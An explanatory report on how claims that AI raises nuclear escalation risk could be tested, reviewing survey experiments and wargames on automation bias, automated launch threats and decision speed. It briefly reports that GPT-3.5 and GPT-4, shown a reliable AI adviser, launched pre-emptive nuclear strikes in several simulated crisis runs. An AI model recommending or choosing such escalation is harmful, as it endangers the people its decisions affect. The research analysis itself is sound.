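# How claims that AI raises the risk of nuclear escalation could be tested

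## What the claims say and what would count as a test

Nuclear-armed states are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems they use to watch for attack, analyse intelligence and plan military operations. Many analysts predict that this will make nuclear war more likely, through several mechanisms. Others predict that AI will provide better information and so make decisions steadier. Neither side has much evidence, because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war and governments keep the relevant systems secret. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence from sources such as experiments, games, exercises and old records.

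### Command, advice and escalation

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists its five usual functions: situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, force management (logistics, maintenance and readiness) and force direction (issuing orders to the forces). Machines already do much of this work. To warn of a missile attack, the United States relies on infrared and radar data that computers process with little human help before operators interpret the result.

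A decision-support system is software that gives a human assessments, predictions or recommended actions but leaves the decision to the human. Long describes a gradual path towards such systems. American presidents already have the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions. The same pages could appear on a tablet, then with links to databases, then in an interface that predicts what the president wants to know, and finally in one that recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. He thinks each step probably adds some risk. "AI in nuclear decisions" can refer to any of these systems, so a finding about a searchable binder may not hold for software that recommends actions.

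Only some information about how far governments have integrated AI into nuclear operations is public. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the Pentagon is for now prioritizing AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work over AI for nuclear operations. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams doubts that such pledges are enough. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting, and that human control means little if leaders only have time to rely on the machine's assessment. Most of the predictions below therefore concern humans who remain formally in charge.

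In this report, escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including the use of nuclear weapons. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn pictured it as a ladder of 44 rungs, though states can skip rungs or climb down. Some escalation is deliberate. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses "inadvertent" for cases where a state crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but its opponent considers significant. Escalation can also be accidental, when a weapon is used incorrectly or without authorisation, or catalytic, when a third party's action sets two other states against each other.

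### Five claims and the predictions against them

The over-reliance claim is that people in a nuclear crisis will follow a machine's warnings or advice even when they are wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a setting where this could matter, in which a president with minutes to decide receives a menu of countermoves devised by an algorithm. The usual historical example is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed an American attack and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future Petrov would leave the judgement to the machine. He cites laboratory work by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people who monitored a system unaided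 did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The aided group missed events that the aid did not flag, and obeyed it even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. This is good evidence that the bias exists, although the task was very different from work in a nuclear warning centre.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Horowitz expects this to become common once early enthusiasm for a technology has worn off. In one survey he cites, soldiers who needed air support preferred a crewed aircraft to an equally capable drone. Politicians may be even harder to persuade. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that national leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine that contradicts it.

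Another objection is that better sensing would leave fewer wrong warnings to follow. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other tools could detect a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its output for an attack. Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm modest compared with that of the semi-automated process already in use.

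The speed claim is that AI makes escalation more likely by shortening the time for decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could speed up escalation spirals while flooding leaders with information. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons with AI-enabled guidance could cut that to under ten minutes because sensors detect them late. Horowitz suggests a less direct route, in which governments that fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think may plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning, before enemy missiles land, or authorise lower commanders in advance to use them.

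He also sets out the contrary case, in which faster recognition of a launch gives the leader more minutes to decide. The time left for deliberation is the interval between detection and impact, minus the time people and machines need to process and confirm the warning. AI in the attacker's weapons can shorten that interval, while AI in the defender's warning system can shorten the processing. Which effect is larger is a technical question whose answer is probably classified. Whether a leader with eight minutes chooses differently from one with twenty is a psychological question that experimenters can study without access to secret systems.

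The misattribution claim is that an ambiguous attack by an autonomous system could be blamed on the wrong state and draw nuclear powers into war. Its main proponent is again James Johnson, whose *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) argues that technology is making it easier for a third party, even one without a state, to provoke such a war deliberately. A summary of his article, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with an episode from 2016, when a website invented an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. The episode fits the claim only in part. A senior official did believe a fabrication, but no weapon was involved, and Israel's defence ministry denied the story, which ended the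 matter. Johnson acknowledges that many Cold War strategists thought catalytic war unworkable. A government that does not know who attacked it may also prefer to wait and find out.

That last possibility belongs to a wider dispute about uncertainty. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) turns this dispute into three competing hypotheses about new technology. Uncertainty may frighten states into striking first, or it may make them hold back. The third hypothesis is that the danger comes from misplaced certainty, when a state trusts its new capability so much that it attempts an aggressive campaign against the other side's nuclear forces. The hypotheses concern cyber weapons, but all three transfer easily to AI, and they predict different behaviour in the same crisis.

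The automated-threat claim is that handing nuclear launch to a machine makes nuclear threats more credible or more effective, and so tempts states to do it. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel cannot swerve, so the other must. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this to nuclear threats. A leader's threat to attack a state that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be irrational, whereas a computer launches whenever its programmed conditions arise. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British politicians and citizens and found some support for it. The nearest historical precedent is the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system. Sceptics doubt that nuclear threats for offensive purposes are believable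 at all. Evidence that automated threats frighten their targets would also not show that governments would be tempted enough to automate launch, since leaders usually want to stay free to change their decisions in a war.

The escalatory-advice claim is that AI models themselves tend to recommend or choose escalation. Futurism reported that Jacquelyn Schneider, the first author of the cyber study, is among the experts who fear that a flawed system might tell Pentagon officials that nuclear conflict is unavoidable. Kenneth Payne's crisis games between language models at King's College London have made the claim famous. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on crisis games held in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an argument for the opposite prediction. Wars and militarised crises are rare, so an algorithm that learns from the historical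 pattern of events should treat war as improbable. This is plausible for a statistical warning model but much less so for a language model, which learns from what people have written, and people write far more about wars than about uneventful weeks.

Opposing claims about whether people trust AI too much or too little can both be right at different times. Horowitz proposes that trust in a new technology passes through a period of overconfidence, then one of too little trust, and finally one in which trust matches performance. If so, an experiment run while officers are overconfident in AI could find automation bias, and the same experiment five years later could find aversion. A test therefore has to specify which people it covers, which system they use, and how much experience they have with it.

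### Why the record settles little

CSIS reviewed the literature for its 2023 games and found that arguments about AI's destabilising effect had not gone beyond literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames. It concluded that "hypotheses about risk and escalation have not been tested". Researchers have run several experiments since then, but Horowitz wrote in March 2026 that there was still no empirical evidence for deciding between the competing arguments.

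The criticism matters because a scenario's author chooses every step, so the story cannot contradict the author's theory. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, attributes the shortage of evidence to the absence of any nuclear use since 1945 and of any AI-enabled war between nuclear powers, and fills the gap with two fictional accounts of a war over Taiwan. He rightly presents them as illustrations. A scenario can show that a sequence of events is conceivable and expose a step that planners had overlooked. An illustrative wargame is less predictable because the players make real choices, but if it is played only once, there is nothing to compare those choices with.

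The 81 years without nuclear use in war since 1945 are only weak evidence against the pessimists. If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, p, and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years in a row without nuclear use is (1 − p)^81. With p at 1%, that chance is 44%, so the record would be unsurprising. The highest p consistent with the record at 95% confidence is about 3.6%, found by setting (1 − p)^81 equal to 0.05. A common shortcut, three divided by the number of years, gives nearly the same figure (3/81, or 3.7%).

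The record is thus compatible with any annual chance from practically zero up to about 3.7%. At the top of that range, the chance of at least one nuclear use within a decade would be 31%. These figures assume a constant rate, which is certainly false, because the risk during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 cannot have been the same as in an ordinary month. Dropping that assumption only makes the record harder to interpret.

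The effect of AI is even harder to judge, because AI of the present kind has existed for only a few of those years. If AI doubled the annual chance of nuclear use from 1% to 2%, the probability of a decade without nuclear use would fall only from 90% to 82%. Ten more years without nuclear use would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the doubling had happened.

### Breaking a claim into links

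The over-reliance claim, as usually stated, leaves out five things that have to happen between a machine's error and a nuclear war. Researchers can observe parts of this process, but not the war at the end of it.

| Link in the chain | Where evidence could come from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A false warning occurs | Warning-centre logs; trials of the software on recorded launches and simulated attacks | Logs are secret, and no real nuclear attack exists to test against |
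| Someone passes it on | Operators' choices in exercises; accounts of past false alarms | Armed forces control access to both |
| The decision-maker believes it | Judgements of how likely an attack is, in experiments and games | Participants know that the danger is not real |
| No other check stops it | Safety reviews; exercises that run the whole procedure | The procedures are secret |
| An order follows | Choices in simulated crises | No real case exists |

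In 1983 Petrov broke the chain by declining to pass the warning on. Belief is the easiest link to study from outside government, which is why it has attracted psychologists. Other checks are the hardest link to judge without official help. Williams calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are periodic independent examinations of the safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A review that covered AI could supply some of the information that outsiders lack.

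The overall probability of a mistaken launch order is the probability of a false warning multiplied by the probability of each later link, given that the earlier ones have happened. Evidence about one link cannot settle the claim, because AI may make some links more likely and others less likely. In an invented example, an existing system produces ten false warnings over some period and operators pass on 10% of them, so one reaches the leadership. A better system produces only four, but operators trust it more and pass on 30%, so an average of 1.2 reach the leadership. Someone who measured only false warnings would conclude that the new system was much safer, and someone who measured only trust would conclude that the danger had tripled, when the number of false warnings reaching the leadership had risen slightly.

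The links may also depend on one another. If two independent checks each miss one false warning in ten, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the same AI model feeds both checks, they will tend to fail together, and the share that both miss could rise towards one in ten. Even a well-designed experiment with one participant and one screen cannot detect this.

The other claims also depend on a series of steps. For misattribution, an attack must be ambiguous, investigators must name the wrong culprit, leaders must believe them, and retaliation must follow before anyone corrects the error. For escalatory advice, a model must recommend escalation, the recommendation must reach a leader, and the leader must act on it. Games between AI models provide evidence only about the first of these steps, what a model recommends.

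### What a test needs

A link becomes testable once a study has a measurable outcome, such as the share of operators who report a warning as genuine, the minutes a group spends before deciding, or the place of its chosen response on a ranked list of military options. "Strategic stability" is too vague to serve as an outcome. Horowitz remarks that the idea is much clearer in the abstract than in the specific.

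The study also needs a comparison without AI. People sometimes believe false alarms from human analysts too, so if 40% of officers believed a wrong AI warning, researchers would still need to know how many would have believed the same warning from a colleague or from older equipment. The CSIS games instead compared players who knew the extent of a rival's AI with players who did not, and the report recommends adding a condition with no AI capability. A test of the over-reliance claim also needs AI advice that is right in some cases and wrong in others. If the advice is always wrong, a participant who rejects all of it will appear to have good judgement, and the researcher can't tell sound scepticism from algorithm aversion.

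A test also requires naming, in advance, a result that would count against the claim. Otherwise, supporters can fit opposite results to it. They can attribute rash play in a game to overconfidence caused by AI, and cautious play to uncertainty about AI that will prove dangerous in a longer crisis. Researchers can prevent this through pre-registration, which means publishing the hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis before collecting the data. Pre-registration also protects against chance findings. A researcher who examines ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive, and may then report only that outcome.

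A suitable commitment for the over-reliance claim might be that the claim fails for this link if officers pass on wrong warnings from AI no more often than wrong warnings from a human analyst. Testing this requires a large sample. A study needs roughly 350 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, so finding no difference among thirty players is weak evidence that none exists.

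Finally, those people should resemble the real decision-makers. External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for the real people and situations of interest. Schneider and colleagues note that the main ways of generating artificial data can have weak external validity, above all when the stakes are high. Who the decision-makers are depends on the link being tested. Trained operators on a watch floor pass on warnings, and a military has enough of them for a proper experiment if it chooses to allow one. The order itself involves a handful of heads of government and their closest advisers, who are unlikely to volunteer. Studies of students and members of the public can show whether a psychological effect exists, but the effect could be weaker in trained officers and stronger in a frightened, exhausted president.

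## Pre-registered survey experiments

A survey experiment measures how one detail of a crisis changes what people believe or prefer. Researchers write a short account of the crisis in two or more versions that differ only in that detail. A computer assigns each respondent to a version at random, everyone answers the same questions, and the researchers compare the answers. Hawks, doves, experts and people who have just watched the news are all equally likely to get any version, so a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the detail.

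If 400 people read each version and about half of each group supports a military strike, the gap between the two percentages has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Gaps of three or four points will often appear by chance, so researchers conventionally treat only gaps above about seven points as statistically significant.

Random assignment supports comparisons only between people assigned at the same time. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes an experiment on American support for a nuclear strike in an imagined war with Iran. The researchers tested six versions with different casualty figures on one day in September 2024 and added a seventh version five weeks later. Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in between, so the news could have affected answers to the seventh version.

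### A Russian threat to Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz's work is the model case for testing the automated-threat claim. Their respondents read about a crisis set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine has formally ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his army has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

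In the non-automated version, respondents read that "Putin would make the final decision" and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order to the Russian military. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents also read that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision" and that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the order had been given and the system was switched on.

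Schwartz and Horowitz measured the credibility of the threat by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They measured the threat's effectiveness by asking how strongly respondents supported or opposed British participation in crossing that line, on a seven-point scale. Other questions covered the threat from Russia, military spending, British nuclear disarmament and the risk of an accidental launch.

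The researchers ran the experiment three times. Study 1, in September 2023, surveyed 800 UK citizens from the online panel Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Study 2, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 citizens and dropped both sentences about the final decision, because a real automated system might well include an override. Study 3, in October 2024, put the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) through the polling company YouGov.

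| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
| Threats compared | One per person | One per person | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
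| Perceived risk of accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The credibility result among citizens is solid, since it appeared in two samples and held under the milder wording. The evidence that automation makes people back down is weaker. In Study 1, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, against 10.9% when it was not. With about 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly 4 to 14 points. But strong opposition was only one of seven answers, and overall support for crossing the line was between 42% and 47% in both groups, so automation seems to have strengthened existing opposition more than it reduced support.

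In Study 2 the effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction but not significant. The milder wording is an obvious explanation, but not the only one. The two studies took place five months apart, without random assignment between them, and an effect of this size can easily be significant in one sample but not in another.

The nine-percentage-point gap among MPs amounts to a net change of ten or eleven people. The gap comes from reducing the seven-point scale to support or no support. On the full scale, the shift was 0.18 points. Because MPs answered questions on three outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if automation made no difference) below about 0.017. The reported p-value for the nine-point gap is about 0.02, so the finding is suggestive and needs to be repeated.

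The MPs had read that intelligence agencies confirmed an automatic system was running, yet on average they put the chance of a Russian launch at 39%. Someone who fully accepted the text would have answered close to 100%. Some MPs may have suspected a bluff, expected the machine to fail or assumed that Putin would intervene. Automation may therefore not make a threat more credible to politicians, or these politicians may not have believed what they read about the automation. Asking them whether they thought the system was active would distinguish these explanations.

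Schwartz and Horowitz offer two reasons why MPs might back down without finding the threat more believable. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, which cannot be bargained with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented computer-controlled threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters. The second explanation was already part of their theory, but they added the first to explain the MPs' answers. A future survey could test the uncertainty explanation by asking MPs for a range as well as a best guess.

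### Predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses with OSF, an online registry for research plans. They predicted that automated threats would be more credible and more effective, and would also make people more afraid of an accident. They also predicted downsides for Russia: British citizens would see it as more threatening, want more military spending, and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Study 1 did not support any of these last three predictions.

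Without a registered plan, the researchers could have left out those questions, and the article would have seemed to confirm the whole theory. They could also have claimed that they expected the result, since it is easy to write a theory afterwards in which automation gives a state leverage at no cost. Instead, readers can see that the theory was right about credibility and wrong about costs. The error about costs also matters in practice, because a state that faces no extra cost for automating its threats has more reason to do it.

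Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that respondents' answers could not shift any further, because any nuclear threat had already made Russia look very threatening and disarmament very unattractive. An earlier version of the article helps in judging this explanation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists eleven registered hypotheses, while the published article presents six. The other five concern an ambiguous warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Every respondent read this warning and answered questions about it before seeing an explicit threat.

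Replacing the ambiguous warning with an explicit nuclear threat raised fear of Russia and support for military spending, and lowered support for disarmament. The questions could therefore detect a change, but automation added no significant further change. This may be a ceiling effect, in which the explicit threat had already pushed answers close to the limits of the scales. Or the public may fear nuclear threats without caring much whether a person or a machine would launch the weapons. A scenario with a milder threat would leave more room on the scales and could distinguish between these explanations.

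MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat and 39.1% after the automated one, so nearly all the gain in credibility came from making the threat explicit. Explicitness also accounted for about two thirds of the total shift in MPs' willingness to back down. A leader who wanted to frighten British politicians would get most of the benefit from an explicit threat, without giving up control of a nuclear weapon.

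No respondent in any of the three studies had to decide whether to automate a launch system, so the results don't show whether governments would be tempted to do it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call their effects "meaningful but modest" and consider most leaders unlikely to take such an extreme step. Researchers could test this with the same method by putting respondents in the threatening government's place and offering them an automated system with a stated risk of accidents.

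### A wrong warning about North Korea

Survey experiments can also test the over-reliance claim. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao summarises an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. Each participant had one minute and 45 seconds for each of five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. They saw 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications, then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first.

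After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless. One group judged from the indicators alone. The other two groups also saw an assessment that Tao had written but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. It put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The supposed AI had been reliable in all four earlier crises for one of these groups, but had made one glaring error for the other.

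In the fifth crisis, 31.4% of people whose AI had been reliable launched a nuclear strike, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail. Seeing a single failure apparently led people to rely on their own judgement again. If trained operators respond the same way, showing them a failure would be an easy remedy.

These percentages come from small groups, with 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. The gap between the reliable-AI group and the group without AI is 22.6 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 41 points, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Tao's summary also mentions no pre-registration, so the result is best treated as exploratory until someone repeats it under a registered plan.

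The bigger weakness is that no group received the same wrong warning from a human analyst. Tao acknowledges that people might have followed a human just as readily. The experiment also had no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, so participants who had seen the AI fail could have been cautious because of algorithm aversion.

Most participants (68%) reported no relevant expertise, and only 9% had a military affiliation. Tao suggests the bias could be smaller in a real crisis, because people would make more effort and senior officials may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because real operators would be under more stress and might have seen their system work for years, whereas participants had only four practice rounds. A far larger pre-registered survey experiment, with 9,000 people in nine countries, has studied automation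 bias in a military setting.

Tao also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without AI advice, but with a reliable AI adviser GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are long obsolete, so these results are not evidence of how current systems would behave.

### What respondents know and risk

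Survey respondents risk nothing by supporting an air strike, so their answers are a poor guide to how many people would back down in a real crisis. The difference in answers between two versions of a scenario is more reliable, because both groups are responding to a hypothetical. Even so, real fear might make the distinction between a computer and a president matter much less, or more.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that their scenario is plausible. They cite press reports that US intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The Biden administration also simulated a crisis in which Moscow demanded an end to all Western military aid to Ukraine. These reports support the choice of scenario, but they don't show that people would act the way they answered in the survey.

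A more specific objection is that the experiment told respondents the automated system was real, while a government facing such a threat would have to judge that for itself. Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately presented both threats in a strong form and left the role of uncertainty to later research. In their *Autopilot* essay, they accept that proving a system is automated would be difficult, because a state would be unlikely to share its source code and would have good reason to bluff. But they argue that a reasonable possibility of automation may be frightening enough.

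That answer goes beyond their data. If the effect on MPs shrank in proportion to belief, a government that thought there was a 30% chance the system was real would become less than three points more inclined to back down, instead of nine. Uncertainty might instead increase the fear, as the authors' explanation of the MP results implies. An experiment could settle this by varying how confident the intelligence agencies are that the system is real, from "confirmed" to "unable to verify".

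Showing MPs both versions raises a different problem, but the standard alternative needs a much larger sample. In that alternative, a between-subjects design, each MP sees only one version and researchers compare the two groups' answers. Two groups of 58 MPs could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points or more. Detecting a nine-point difference would take about 450 MPs in each group, and the House of Commons has only 650 members.

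In a within-subjects design, each person answers after both versions, so stable differences between people cancel out. Suppose answers have standard deviation σ and each person's two answers have correlation r. With N people, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²(1 − r)/N, compared with 4σ²/N when the same people are split into two equal groups. At r = 0.6, the within-subjects variance is one fifth as large, so 117 MPs provide as much precision as 585 split into two groups.

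Because each MP sees both versions, the second answer may depend on the first. ​An MP can guess that the study is about automation and give the answer the researchers seem to want. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment by Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, who found that telling some respondents more about the researchers' hypotheses hardly changed the results. People may also repeat their first answer to appear consistent, but that would hide a real effect, not create one. If the MPs had wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have called the automated threat more credible, but they did not.

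Seeing two options side by side can change respondents' preferences. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports that respondents in the Iran experiment first chose between continuing a ground war and launching a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, depending on their group. Later they all saw both strikes together, and support for nuclear use rose because the smaller strike now looked like the lesser evil. Schwartz and Horowitz randomised the order of the two threats, which prevents the order from favouring either version but does not remove the contrast between them, whereas a real government would face only one version.

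Surveys also record the first reaction of one person sitting alone, without objections from advisers, calls from allies or a response from Russia. This makes them much less useful for predicting what a cabinet would do than for predicting public opinion, which consists largely of such separate reactions. Public opinion can in turn influence leaders. In an experiment described in *Atomic Responsiveness*, high public support made UK parliamentarians and British and American government employees more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a state without nuclear weapons. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), favourable public opinion also made other countries' nuclear threats look more credible to policymakers.

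### Access to respondents

Survey experiments require no secret data, so researchers can publish everything they used. Schwartz and Horowitz have posted their replication files. The US Air Force's research office partly funded their work, so the subject is evidently not too sensitive for a military sponsor. Researchers can also recruit citizens quickly. The Iran researchers surveyed about 2,500 Americans in a single day.

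Politicians are much harder to reach than citizens. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Britain partly because YouGov could supply a sample of MPs, which is rarely possible elsewhere. YouGov limited the number of questions, so the researchers dropped those on fear of Russia, military spending and disarmament. As a result, the predictions that failed among citizens have never been tested among MPs. The 117 MPs who took part were fairly representative of the House of Commons by party, with Labour making up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House, but ordinary MPs do not decide how Britain responds to a nuclear threat.

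The cheapest improvement is to ask new MPs the same pre-registered questions after each general election and pool the results. There is evidence that politicians and citizens often respond similarly to experimental treatments, which gives some reason to use large public samples in the meantime, especially to choose the wording of the few questions that MPs will answer.

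## Experimental wargames with human players

In a wargame, people play one side in an imagined conflict and decide together what to do. Traditional wargames are long and detailed, and organisers usually run them only once, so they have no other result to compare with. An experimental wargame is a simplified crisis game that researchers run many times, randomly varying one or more features to measure their effect. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, sets out the basic requirement that some games include the feature of interest and others do not, while the scenario, timing and type of player stay the same.

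The rules must be simple, because every extra rule makes the game longer and gives teams another reason to behave differently. Researchers should decide in advance what will count as escalation, usually by giving teams a fixed list of actions. Free discussion produces richer material, but someone has to interpret it afterwards, and knowing which result the theory predicts may bias their interpretation.

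Unlike surveys, wargames record how a group handles disagreement. One player in the cyber-nuclear game run by Schneider and colleagues reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". A survey would have counted that player as a supporter of nuclear use.

### Confidence in a cyber weapon

That game had 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which has a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". Players divided up roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. After each scenario, the team chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote a plan, and each player completed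 a survey. The two scenarios took about three hours.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. One group had a cyber weapon that was very likely to stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons. A second group learned that Other State had such a weapon against them. A third group was in both situations, and a control group was in neither.

| | Weapon and vulnerability | Weapon only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
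|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | 92% | 82% | Did not have it | Did not have it |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The results contradict the hypothesis that fear of a technical weakness drives states to strike first. Teams that were only vulnerable never used nuclear weapons, and no team cited the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using them. The results better support the hypothesis that uncertainty encourages restraint. Among players whose teams were only vulnerable, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons.

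Misplaced certainty has the most support. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on the cyber weapon. Nineteen of the 39 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Some teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway.

Each condition had somewhat fewer than 30 teams, so the nuclear-use rates of 21% and 11% represent only about six teams and three teams. That difference could easily be due to chance. Across the pooled conditions, about nine teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, compared with none without it. Chance alone would produce such a split less than once in a hundred times.

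"Overconfidence" is harder to establish than the difference in behaviour, because the handout said that the weapon would probably work, so teams that relied on it were believing their briefing. Schneider and colleagues reasonably answer that the handout on the vulnerability used almost the same words and players took it less seriously. But people given a special weapon in a game may also assume that the organisers want them to use it. Just over 30% of teams without the weapon added one in the second scenario, which suggests that the appeal of cyber attacks did not come only from being given the weapon. But those teams had read a handout saying that they had no access to Other State's nuclear command and control, which could have given them the idea.

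The most relevant result for the automated-threat claim is that some vulnerable teams decided to let lower commanders, or machines, launch nuclear weapons if Other State cut the cabinet off, though the researchers had not varied this directly. One team planned to announce that all its nuclear sites could retaliate autonomously if it suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. No respondent in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys had to decide whether to automate, so the wargame result is a useful sign that people will consider it without prompting. The teams' main motive was to protect their ability to retaliate, though some also hoped to deter the enemy. Schneider and colleagues support this with quotations from the teams' plans. A follow-up could add "automate launch" to the list of actions and compare how often teams in each condition choose it.

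The researchers call the game "quasi-experimental", a term that normally describes studies without random assignment. Their study did use random assignment, but the label is still a fair warning of its limits. They recruited players where they could, in twelve rounds of play at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and through an online version. Some rounds consisted mostly of naval officers and others of graduate students. Random assignment makes the four conditions comparable on average, but it cannot make the players representative of any government, and researchers have little control over what happens once a team starts talking.

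### An AI weapon near Taiwan

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, varied the quality of an AI system. Their 107 players, in 21 teams, had academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds. They played senior US officials advising the president on a crisis set in 2026, in which small Chinese militia boats harass a US aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The carrier group has a new AI-enabled weapon that can fire automatically or only select targets.

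In the first move, teams recommended rules for using the weapon. The briefing described the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training each as high or low, and the researchers assigned the four combinations at random. In the second move, every team learned that the president had allowed automatic fire and that a misfire had killed members of the Chinese militia. The researchers also randomly assigned whether China then sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and the teams recommended a response.

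China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended, while the crew's training had no detectable effect. Teams seemed to respond to the weapon's accuracy, but the difference fell short of statistical significance. These two null results are only weak evidence that training and accuracy don't matter, because each comparison was between groups of just ten or eleven teams. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group chooses an action about 55 to 60 percentage points more often than the other.

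The game can't show whether an AI accident is more or less escalatory than an ordinary one, because every team faced a misfire by the AI weapon and none faced the same deaths caused by a human gunner. Adding more teams would not fix this. The briefing also said that crewed defences could not respond quickly enough to the growing threats, which gave players a strong reason to switch the weapon on. Lamparth and colleagues also used the game to compare people with language models, and a shared scenario was enough for that purpose.

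### Losing a drone or a crew

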